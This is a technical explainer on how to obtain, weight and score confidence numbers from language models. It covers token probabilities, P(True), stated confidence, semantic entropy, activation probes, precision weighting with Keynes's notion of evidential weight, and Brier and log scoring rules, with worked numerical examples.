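# Calibrating the confidence of language models and weighting it by the precision of the evidence

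## What a confidence number claims and what precision adds

A language model can attach a number to its answer to indicate how far the reader should trust it. Asked for the longest river in Poland, it may write "the Vistula, 80% confident". The 80% is accurate if, among all the answers to which the model gives 80%, 80 in every 100 are right. Researchers call this match between confidence and frequency calibration. One correct answer does not show that the 80% is accurate, because the Vistula would be just as correct if the model had said 60% or 99%.

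Whether a confidence number is calibrated depends on the group of questions it is checked against. Suppose the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 95% of the time in geography and 65% of the time in pharmacology. Over an even mix of the two subjects, that 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it will badly mislead a pharmacist. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists calibration among the properties that hold only relative to a distribution of questions.

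A language model writes a confidence number the same way it writes other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, often partly at random, and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets out this process formally. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers and on rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

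These token probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely an answer is to be correct. One true answer can have its probability split among several wordings ("Vistula", "The Vistula", "the Wisła"). When the model writes "80%", the "80" is also generated text.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 used as the probability that a given answer is correct. It can come from the model's own words (stated confidence), its token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers, or a classifier that reads its internal activations. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which belongs to a question and a particular answer, from uncertainty, which belongs to the question and depends on the spread of answers the model might give. For example, a model might put 50% on the Vistula and 50% on the Oder, or 50% on the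 Vistula and spread the rest over ten rivers. Its confidence in the Vistula is the same in both cases, but its uncertainty is higher in the second because the other answers are more spread out.

A model that gets 80% of a test right and gives 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated on that test, but its numbers are useless for finding the mistakes. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scale. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example by giving 99% to each of its right answers and 98% to each of its wrong ones. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that a system needs discrimination if it is to answer only when it is likely to be right. For a reader to take the number at face value, it must be calibrated, and current models tend to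 be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in a preregistered study that confidence exceeds accuracy on average.

A confidence below 100% can also have quite different causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more evidence or training could reduce it. For example, a model may be unsure when the public library in a small Estonian town first opened, but one trained on the right local newspaper might well know the date. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world, as with the next roll of a fair die, and more reading does not reduce it. For language models, it also arises when a question has many good answers, and Ou and colleagues give dialogue and storytelling as cases. The border between the two kinds is less firm than these definitions suggest, since even a die roll becomes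 partly predictable to someone with a fast enough camera. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the inputs it receives.

### Two records with the same mean

Precision is the inverse of an estimate's variance, 1/σ², so a noisy estimate has low precision. "Precision" is also the name of an unrelated score for classifiers.

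Two hospitals want to know how far to trust a model on drug interactions. One has graded 8 of the model's answers and found 7 right. The other has graded 98 and found 79 right. Suppose each hospital began by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k right answers out of n, the probability that the next answer is right is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 8/10 for the first hospital and 80/100 for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a coin of unknown bias. Each hospital's full belief about the model's accuracy is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible accuracies whose two parameters are the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one.

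| | Small record | Large record |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers | 7 of 8 right | 79 of 98 right |
| Belief about the model's accuracy | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(80, 20) |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 69 | 631 |
| Mean after three more answers, all wrong | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The difference between the columns doesn't matter for a single bet. The probability that the next answer is right is the mean of the curve, whatever its width, so a ticket that pays £1 if that answer is right is worth 80p at either hospital. The variance of that one outcome is also the same, 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, although uncertainty about the model's true accuracy contributes about 0.015 of it for the small record and less than 0.002 for the large one. The difference does matter when a bet covers several answers. The chance that the next three are all right is 0.55 on the small record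 and 0.52 on the large one, because the wider curve gives more probability to the model being very good.

The two records differ most in how much new answers change them. Three wrong answers lower the small record's mean by 0.18 and the large record's by 0.02. Each new answer moves the mean by a fraction of the distance to the new result. That fraction is one divided by the updated total of the two parameters, which gives 1/11 for the first wrong answer on the small record and 1/101 on the large one. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the starting total to control how easily simulated debaters change their opinions. The larger an agent's starting total, the less it shifts when it hears a contrary remark.

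Precision also matters when a hospital combines its own estimate with someone else's. Suppose an independent tester estimates the model's accuracy at 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined estimate of 0.66 at the hospital with the small record and 0.76 at the one with the large record, though both hospitals' own estimates were 0.80.

A confidence number alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, and a reader is most likely to be unsure of this when the number is near 50%. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which has a language model rate scientific hypotheses before and after seeing data, distinguishes two such cases. Strong evidence on both sides of a hypothesis should give a narrow belief distribution around 0.5, while the absence of any relevant evidence should give a diffuse one.

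A language model's current answer also doesn't show how it will respond to new evidence. Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. They gave models coin tosses either as a list or as a summary of the counts, which an ideal reasoner would treat as the same evidence. They picked cases where both formats led to the same estimate, then added the same new tosses to each. The estimates diverged in five of the six models they tested this way.

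### Keynes on the weight of evidence

The word "weight" in this sense goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who gave the subject a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921, though he admitted he was unsure how much it mattered. He distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from the weight, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because it provides "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". In Keynes's example, one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the urn with the known proportion.

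Keynes rejected an idea very close to equating weight with precision. The measure of spread at the time was the "probable error", the distance from the best estimate within which the true value has an even chance of lying. Keynes granted that it usually shrinks as evidence accumulates, but he showed with a small numerical example that it can also grow.

The hospital example is another such case. After the three wrong answers, the belief based on the small record is Beta(8, 5), and its standard deviation has risen from 0.121 to 0.130. The hospital has more evidence than before but a less precise estimate. The precision of a Beta distribution with mean m is (α + β + 1)/(m(1 − m)), where α and β are its two parameters. At a fixed mean, precision grows with the amount of evidence, but it falls as the mean moves towards one half. Precision is therefore a good proxy for weight when two beliefs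 share a mean, as they do in the table, and a rougher one otherwise. Philosophers have not agreed on a measure of weight to replace it. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends one candidate, from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which measures weight by the degree of imprecision in a probability.

When the weight of the evidence is low, the obvious response is to look for more. Keynes saw the appeal of this but could find no principle for when to stop looking, and called it "a very confusing problem".

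When a decision is narrow enough, arithmetic can show when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose that a hospital will let staff use the model only if its estimated accuracy is at least 0.70, and that it could grade three more answers before deciding. With the large record, grading them would be pointless, because even three failures would leave the estimate at 0.78. With the small record, two failures out of three would lower the estimate to 0.69, and the chance of at least two is about one in eight. Whether to grade them then depends on the cost of grading and the harm a wrong decision would cause. Most decisions are not this clearly defined, and Keynes's worry still applies to those.

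Keynes returned to the idea in a footnote to the *General Theory* (1936), where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean the same thing as "very improbable", and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) aims to trace this link between uncertainty and weight.

### Where "precision-weighted" comes from

Weighting evidence by its precision began with measurement. In 1809, Carl Friedrich Gauss described the precision of observations as a quantity proportional to one over the standard deviation. Precision is now defined as one over the variance. Statisticians who combine independent measurements of the same quantity, from several instruments or clinical trials, weight each by its precision because this gives the weighted average the smallest variance.

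Perception researchers then asked whether people do the same unconsciously. Ernst and Banks (2002) had volunteers judge the height of a raised ridge by sight, by touch, and by both together, and made the picture noisier in steps. They used the precision of people's judgements with each sense alone to predict how much weight each sense should get when both were available. The predicted weight for vision was roughly 80% with a clean picture and roughly 15% with the noisiest. The volunteers' joint judgements came close to the predictions. *Brain Systems for Probabilistic and Dynamic Prediction* (2013) uses the term "precision-weighting" for this kind of result, in which people combine what they see of a moving object's path with what they have learned about where such objects usually end up.

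Predictive processing extended the use of the phrase. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to revise its predictions. An error should change a prediction more when the input is reliable, so a clearly heard word should change a listener's mind more than one half-heard on a crackling phone line. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, trace how precision came to set the strength of each correction. They compare this weighting to the gain in a Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, which gives a new reading more weight when the sensor is good and the running estimate is poor.

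For language models, "precision-weighted calibration" refers to a family of methods rather than a single standard one. These methods all give more weight to less noisy evidence, but they differ in what is treated as noise. Several of them concern judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. *AGORA* (2026) weights each judge by an estimate of its reliability, and compares this with simpler methods, including plain inverse-variance weighting. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives each judge a Beta distribution based on its record on graded items, and weights its verdict by the logarithm of α/β. Under that rule, a judge with 7 right out of 8 has the same weight as a judge with 79 right out of 98. This is correct because a single verdict, like each of the two £1 tickets, is a single bet. The length of the record matters only when it is so short that the starting assumption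 still dominates, and a judge with no record has zero weight.

An engineer first has to obtain a confidence number for each answer, then score those numbers against graded answers, and then diagnose the errors, since one overall score doesn't show whether a model is overconfident on hard questions or underconfident on easy ones. If there are several estimates or pieces of evidence to combine, the engineer next weights them by precision. Correction comes after weighting because combining estimates changes the confidence of the result, so a correction fitted to the separate estimates would no longer fit. The number is ready only after these steps to help decide whether the model should answer, abstain or ask for help.

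## Getting a confidence number out of a model

Before collecting confidence numbers, an engineer has to decide which event they are probabilities of. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, separated two events. P(True) is the probability that one particular answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right when it samples an answer at random. If a model correctly answers "the Vistula" seven times in ten and wrongly answers "the Oder" the other three, the ideal P(IK) is 0.7, but the ideal P(True) is 1 for the Vistula and 0 for the Oder. For conversations in which information accumulates, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) adds a stricter event, which is that the information so far rules out every other answer, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

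The confidence and the grade must also refer to the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested the effect of scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. When they read confidence from token probabilities after the prompt that had produced the model's answer, this switch lowered it by 0.46 on average.

The next step is to decide what counts as correct. If the reference answer is "Vistula", an exact-match rule marks "the River Vistula" wrong, while a rule that looks for the reference inside the answer marks "the Vistula or the Oder" right. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used a word-overlap score with a cut-off of 0.3. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had GPT-4o judge whether the answer and the reference meant the same. A looser rule raises measured accuracy, so it can make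 an overconfident model look calibrated. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, complain that papers often don't state the rule and then compare results obtained under different rules.

Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, declines another 20, and attaches 75% confidence to every reply. Its accuracy is 75% if the engineer drops the refusals and 60% if they count as errors, so its confidence looks either perfectly calibrated or 15 points too high. It is safest to grade only the answers and report the share of refusals beside the result. Replies that a program can't parse raise the same problem, and in Kim and Kang's worst setting they made up about a tenth of the total. When a question is too vague to answer, declining may be the right response. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) deliberately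 includes such questions, and marks a request for clarification as correct and any definite answer as wrong.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

Early work took confidence from the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the question, p₂ is that of the second given the question and the first token, and so on. The engineer needs access to token probabilities, which open-weight models always provide and some commercial services provide in part. Using them requires no extra computation because the model has already calculated them.

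Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.66, and one of twelve such tokens scores 0.28, although the model was equally sure of every token. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N), which gives 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. The geometric mean also gives too little weight to the words that matter. If a river's name has a probability of 0.5 in a ten-token sentence and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each, the product is 0.46, close to the model's real chance of naming that river, but the geometric mean is 0.92.

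Neither formula accounts for different wordings of the same answer. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) give an example where the correct description of a character is "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04, but gave "dedicated" 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore summed the probabilities of each answer's paraphrases, which they made by translating the answer into another language and back. For multiple-choice questions, they also divided each option's probability by the total for all the options. The models of the time (T5, BART and GPT-2) were still badly calibrated.

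Kadavath and colleagues got much better results two years later by labeling the options with letters, so that the model only had to answer "A", "B" or "C". Each option was then a single token, and its probability wasn't split among paraphrases. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format across a wide range of tests. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both its accuracy and its calibration, which suggests that it was better at comparing options than at judging each one alone.

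### P(True)

To judge a single answer, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model the question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is the probability of "A" as the next token. If the model's raw scores for the two letters are a and b, then:

P(True) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

This requires one extra call to generate a single token, and access to that token's probability. The wording of the original answer matters less because the model now judges a claim by choosing a label such as "A", so the probability isn't split among different ways of saying the same thing.

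Implementations differ in ways that change the number. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which studies models that read images, uses the two-way formula and takes the highest score among variants of each letter, such as upper and lower case. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the variants of "True" and "False". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests the twenty most likely tokens from the provider and uses the raw probability of "A". If a model puts 0.6 on "A", 0.2 on "B" and the rest on other tokens, the raw probability is 0.60, while the two-way formula gives 0.75.

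Kadavath and colleagues' models gave poorly calibrated confidence values, typically close to 50%, when asked without any examples. Putting twenty graded examples in the prompt fixed much of this, mainly by improving calibration and less by improving discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

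The extra call is worth making for some models but not others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares P(True) with the summed and averaged log-probabilities of the answer on a set of school science questions. It reports Brier scores, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For the small model Phi-2, P(True) scored about 0.21, against 0.23 for the sum and 0.27 for the average. For Qwen-7B, the sum scored 0.20, against 0.25 for P(True).

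### Stated confidence

The engineer can also ask the model for a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave an early demonstration with GPT-3 in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, though they first had to train the model to do it. They gave it arithmetic questions with its own answers and trained it to state its average accuracy on each type of question as its confidence. They trained it only on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated numbers had a better Brier score (0.22) than the answer's token probability (0.37). On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 0.16, which was worse than the token probability's 0.10 and no better than repeating one fixed number.

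Current chat models will state a confidence without special training. An engineer can request it with the question, as Kim and Kang did by asking for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The engineer can also request it afterwards, in a second call that shows the model its full answer and asks for a score from 0 to 100, with or without step-by-step reasoning first. Asking for both together saves the cost of a second call, but the request can then change the answer. The engineer uses a stated probability as it is and divides a score out of 100 by 100. The method needs only the model's text, which makes it the only cheap option for many commercial models.

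The confidence numbers models give tend to be high and coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of replies on the usual 100-point scale. Numbers on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better, but models still tended to give round numbers, even on scales with unusual endpoints.

If token probabilities are available, the engineer can recover some of the lost detail by averaging over all the numbers the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a digit d from 0 to 9, each standing for a tenth of the scale, and computes:

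c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

A model that puts probability 0.6 on "9", 0.3 on "8" and 0.1 on "5" would most likely write "9", which stands for 0.95. The probability-weighted average of the values the three digits stand for is 0.88.

Phrases such as "probably" or "I think" read more naturally than numbers, but someone has to decide what number each one stands for. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each model uses a given phrase consistently. For 13 models on 11 datasets, they measured how well a model's repeated answers agreed when it used that phrase. A value learned for a phrase on one dataset differed from the measured agreement by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The values for different phrases were also close together. Much of the apparent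 stability in how most models ranked the phrases across tasks came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A table that converts phrases to numbers therefore needs checking on every new task.

### Agreement among samples

If a model has learned the answer to a question, it should give the same answer each time it is asked. The engineer samples m answers, groups those that match, and assigns an answer that appears n times a confidence of n/m. This method needs only the model's text output, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, which is a lot for models that reason at length before answering.

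Matching is easy for numbers and hard for sentences. Kuhn and colleagues' solution was to group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" match as answers to "What is the capital of France?". A small language model trained to recognise entailment does the comparisons, and it agreed with hand labels on 93% to 96% of a sample of 300. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

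SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. An engineer with access to token probabilities can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a discrete version that counts the answers instead, and found that it performed about as well.

Suppose ten samples on Poland's longest river give "Vistula" four times, "The Vistula" twice, "the Wisła" once, "the Oder" twice and "the Warta" once. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.47. Grouping by meaning leaves shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

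SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

The minimum is 0, when all ten agree, and the maximum is 2.30, when all ten differ.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty and has no fixed relation to the probability that a given answer is right. If the samples had split evenly between the Vistula and the Oder, the entropy would be 0.69, lower than in the example, even though the top answer's share would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. Getting a probability requires either using the top answer's share or fitting a conversion from entropy to probability on graded answers. A share of 0.7 from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14, and halving that error takes forty samples.

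Both teams tested how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kuhn and colleagues measured 0.83 on trivia questions with a 30-billion-parameter model. Counting the different meanings gave 0.79, since the model produced an average of 3.9 meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over 30 combinations of model and task and measured 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy without grouping. P(True) improved with model size in their tests, and their models are several generations old, so the gap between P(True) and semantic entropy may have narrowed.

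The method can group answers wrongly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was none. It fails more seriously when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time, because the entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, and say that it doesn't catch consistent ones.

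### Probes on internal activations

Liang and colleagues illustrate how the model's internals can help with consistent errors. A small model's sampled answers to a maths question all agreed on the same wrong result, while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe tries to read such signals directly. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression on the activations h at one token:

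c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The engineer runs the model on questions with known answers, grades the results, and fits the weights w and the constant b to predict the grades. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training questions per dataset. The method requires access to the model's activations, so in practice the model must be open-weight or the engineer's own. Once fitted, the probe takes almost no compute to run.

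Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early version that took more compute because they retrained the whole model along with an added output. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". When trained and tested on trivia, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task, the same classifier's AUROC was only 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.85 and cut the Brier score to 0.11. How well a probe works therefore depends on how closely its training questions match the ones it is used on.

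The probe's position also matters. P(IK) reads the last token of the question, before there is an answer, so it assigns the same confidence to good and bad answers to the same question. Average scores can hide this defect. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator given only the difficulty of each question had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on the last token of the answer can take the answer into account.

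### How much the wording changes the number

Kim and Kang took a fixed set of graded answers from five open models on four datasets and changed only the text before each answer when they read its token probabilities. The geometric mean of those probabilities averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the ranking of answers changed along with the scale. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 on the same answers, so either source could look better depending on the prompt used to read the probabilities. The better source changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes too large to be noise. Most of the difference between prompts came from adding an instruction, even one that only asked for a short answer. The sensible default is to read the probabilities under the prompt that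 produced the answer, and to publish that prompt.

Results on how consistently models state their confidence seem to conflict. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a number between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using two phrasings of the request, and the numbers from the two phrasings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared three reply formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. No pair of formats correlated above 0.25.

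The two results are compatible, because rephrasing a request is a much smaller change than replacing a number with a bet. The correlation is also low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But this clustering can't explain why the model passed on 27% of the questions where it had stated at least 90, since under that scoring answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds.

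Stability under rewording is a weak reason to prefer a confidence measure. When Xia and colleagues tried ten versions of the instruction, stated confidence typically varied by only 0.01 to 0.02, one of the steadiest results in their comparison. But it also hardly changed when the answer changed to one with a different meaning.

The wording of the question can matter more than the wording of the request for confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 methods on five models, using two versions of each question. One version had a single right answer, and the other accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). Each method was scored on how well it picked out the answers to reject, from 0 for random to 1 for perfect. All 16 did worse on the versions with several right answers. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, since a model that knows both factions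 may name either and so appears unsure. Stated confidence fell from 0.61, the second-best score, to 0.26, the worst. Mixing in questions too vague to answer also lowered every method's score.

### Choosing a source

Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on 11 models. They left out sampling because their tests already relied on repeated answers. The table gives their averages for five of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

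| Method | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA | Calibration error, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token probability | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Probe on the question, P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The probes' calibration error is low partly because they were trained on graded questions from the same datasets, while the other three methods in the table were not. No method came first on every measure. Sensitivity matters most when choosing among several candidate answers, which rules out a probe on the question. That probe is a good choice for deciding whether to attempt a question at all, because it can run before the model has written anything.

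In practice, the choice of method usually depends mostly on what access an engineer has to the model. Stated confidence is the fallback when the model returns only text and there is no money for repeated answers. An engineer who can afford ten samples can get a better estimate from them, even without token probabilities.

| Access | Budget | Source to try | Graded answers needed to obtain a score | Main weakness |
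|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | One answer, or one extra call | Stated confidence | None | High, round numbers that barely respond to the answer |
| Text only | About ten answers per question | Share of matching answers, or discrete semantic entropy | None | Misses errors the model repeats; misreads questions with several right answers |
| Token probabilities | No extra calls | Answer token probability | None | Depends on length, phrasing and the preceding prompt |
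| Token probabilities | One extra one-token call | P(True) | None, though about twenty examples help | Poor calibration without examples; gains vary by model |
| Internal activations | Hundreds of graded answers, then almost nothing | Probe on the answer's last token | Hundreds or more | Deteriorates on unfamiliar kinds of question |

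## Scoring confidence with proper scoring rules

Once every answer has a confidence and a grade, the engineer can compute a score for the whole set. Weather forecasters faced this task long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems could tempt forecasters into "playing the system", which meant forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier's remedy was to use the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a language model's answers, the Brier score is:

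B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original version counted the squared difference once for rain and once for no rain, so its values are twice as large.

Suppose a model has answered 200 questions and stated only three different confidence values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Sum of squared differences |
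|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 18.25 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 16.80 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| All | 200 | 136 | 0.68 | 45.05 |

The squared errors of the 200 answers sum to 45.05, so the Brier score is 45.05/200 = 0.2253. The 20 wrong answers with 0.95 confidence are a tenth of the set but contribute 18.05 of that sum, because each adds 0.9025. A right answer with the same confidence adds only 0.0025.

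### Why the true probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if no reported probability has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005; journal version 2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p. The squared difference is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is:

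q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so only stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that missing the true probability by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever that probability is. A miss of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so it takes many graded answers to detect small errors in confidence.

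### The log score and confident errors

The log score is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so lower is again better. Its expected value is:

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The curve therefore has its lowest point at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

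The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier and log scores use different scales, so it helps to divide each penalty by the same rule's penalty for a wrong answer at 0.50. The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer at 0.95 3.6 times as much as one at 0.50, and the log score penalizes it 4.3 times as much, which is not a big difference. At 0.999, the ratios are 4 and 10. The choice of rule therefore matters most for models that often state near-certainty.

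Hoessly discusses a case in which the Brier and log scores rank two forecasts differently. An event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives it 0% while another gives it 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.100 against 0.1125) but the worse expected log score (infinite against 0.40).

A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, helps in choosing between the Brier score and the log score. It assumes that each reader acts on an answer only if its confidence is above a personal threshold t. A reader loses t by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − t by ignoring a right one, so readers with more to lose from errors have higher thresholds. The average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score instead, so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25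 times as much as one of 0.5. The log score therefore suits readers who act only on near-certain answers, such as the pharmacist checking a drug interaction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers models built to output decisions instead of text, also recommends the log score when avoiding catastrophic false confidence matters most.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers with 100% confidence, and a single infinite penalty makes the average log score infinite. The usual fix is to clip the confidence values, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps them at least one millionth away from 0 and 1. A wrong answer at 100% then gets a penalty of 13.8, which adds 0.069 to the average over 200 answers. With a limit of 0.01, it would add 0.023. Two teams can therefore get quite different log scores from the same data, so each should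 publish its limit. The Brier score needs no clipping, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a separate reason to prefer it as a training reward.

### A score that rewards exaggeration

Absolute error, the plain distance |p − y|, looks like a simpler version of the Brier score. Its expected value is:

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The expected absolute error is a straight line in the stated confidence p, so its lowest point is at one end. If the probability q that the answer is right is above one half, the best report is 1, and if it is below one half, the best report is 0. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery make the same criticism of the linear score, which rewards a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. For right-or-wrong outcomes, that score equals one minus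 the absolute error.

The 200 answers show how much damage this can do. The table scores the model's own numbers and four replacements for them:

| Confidence given to the 200 answers | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.2253 | 0.692 |
| Recalibrated: 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.404 | 0.2020 | 0.591 |
| 0.68 for every answer | 0.435 | 0.2176 | 0.627 |
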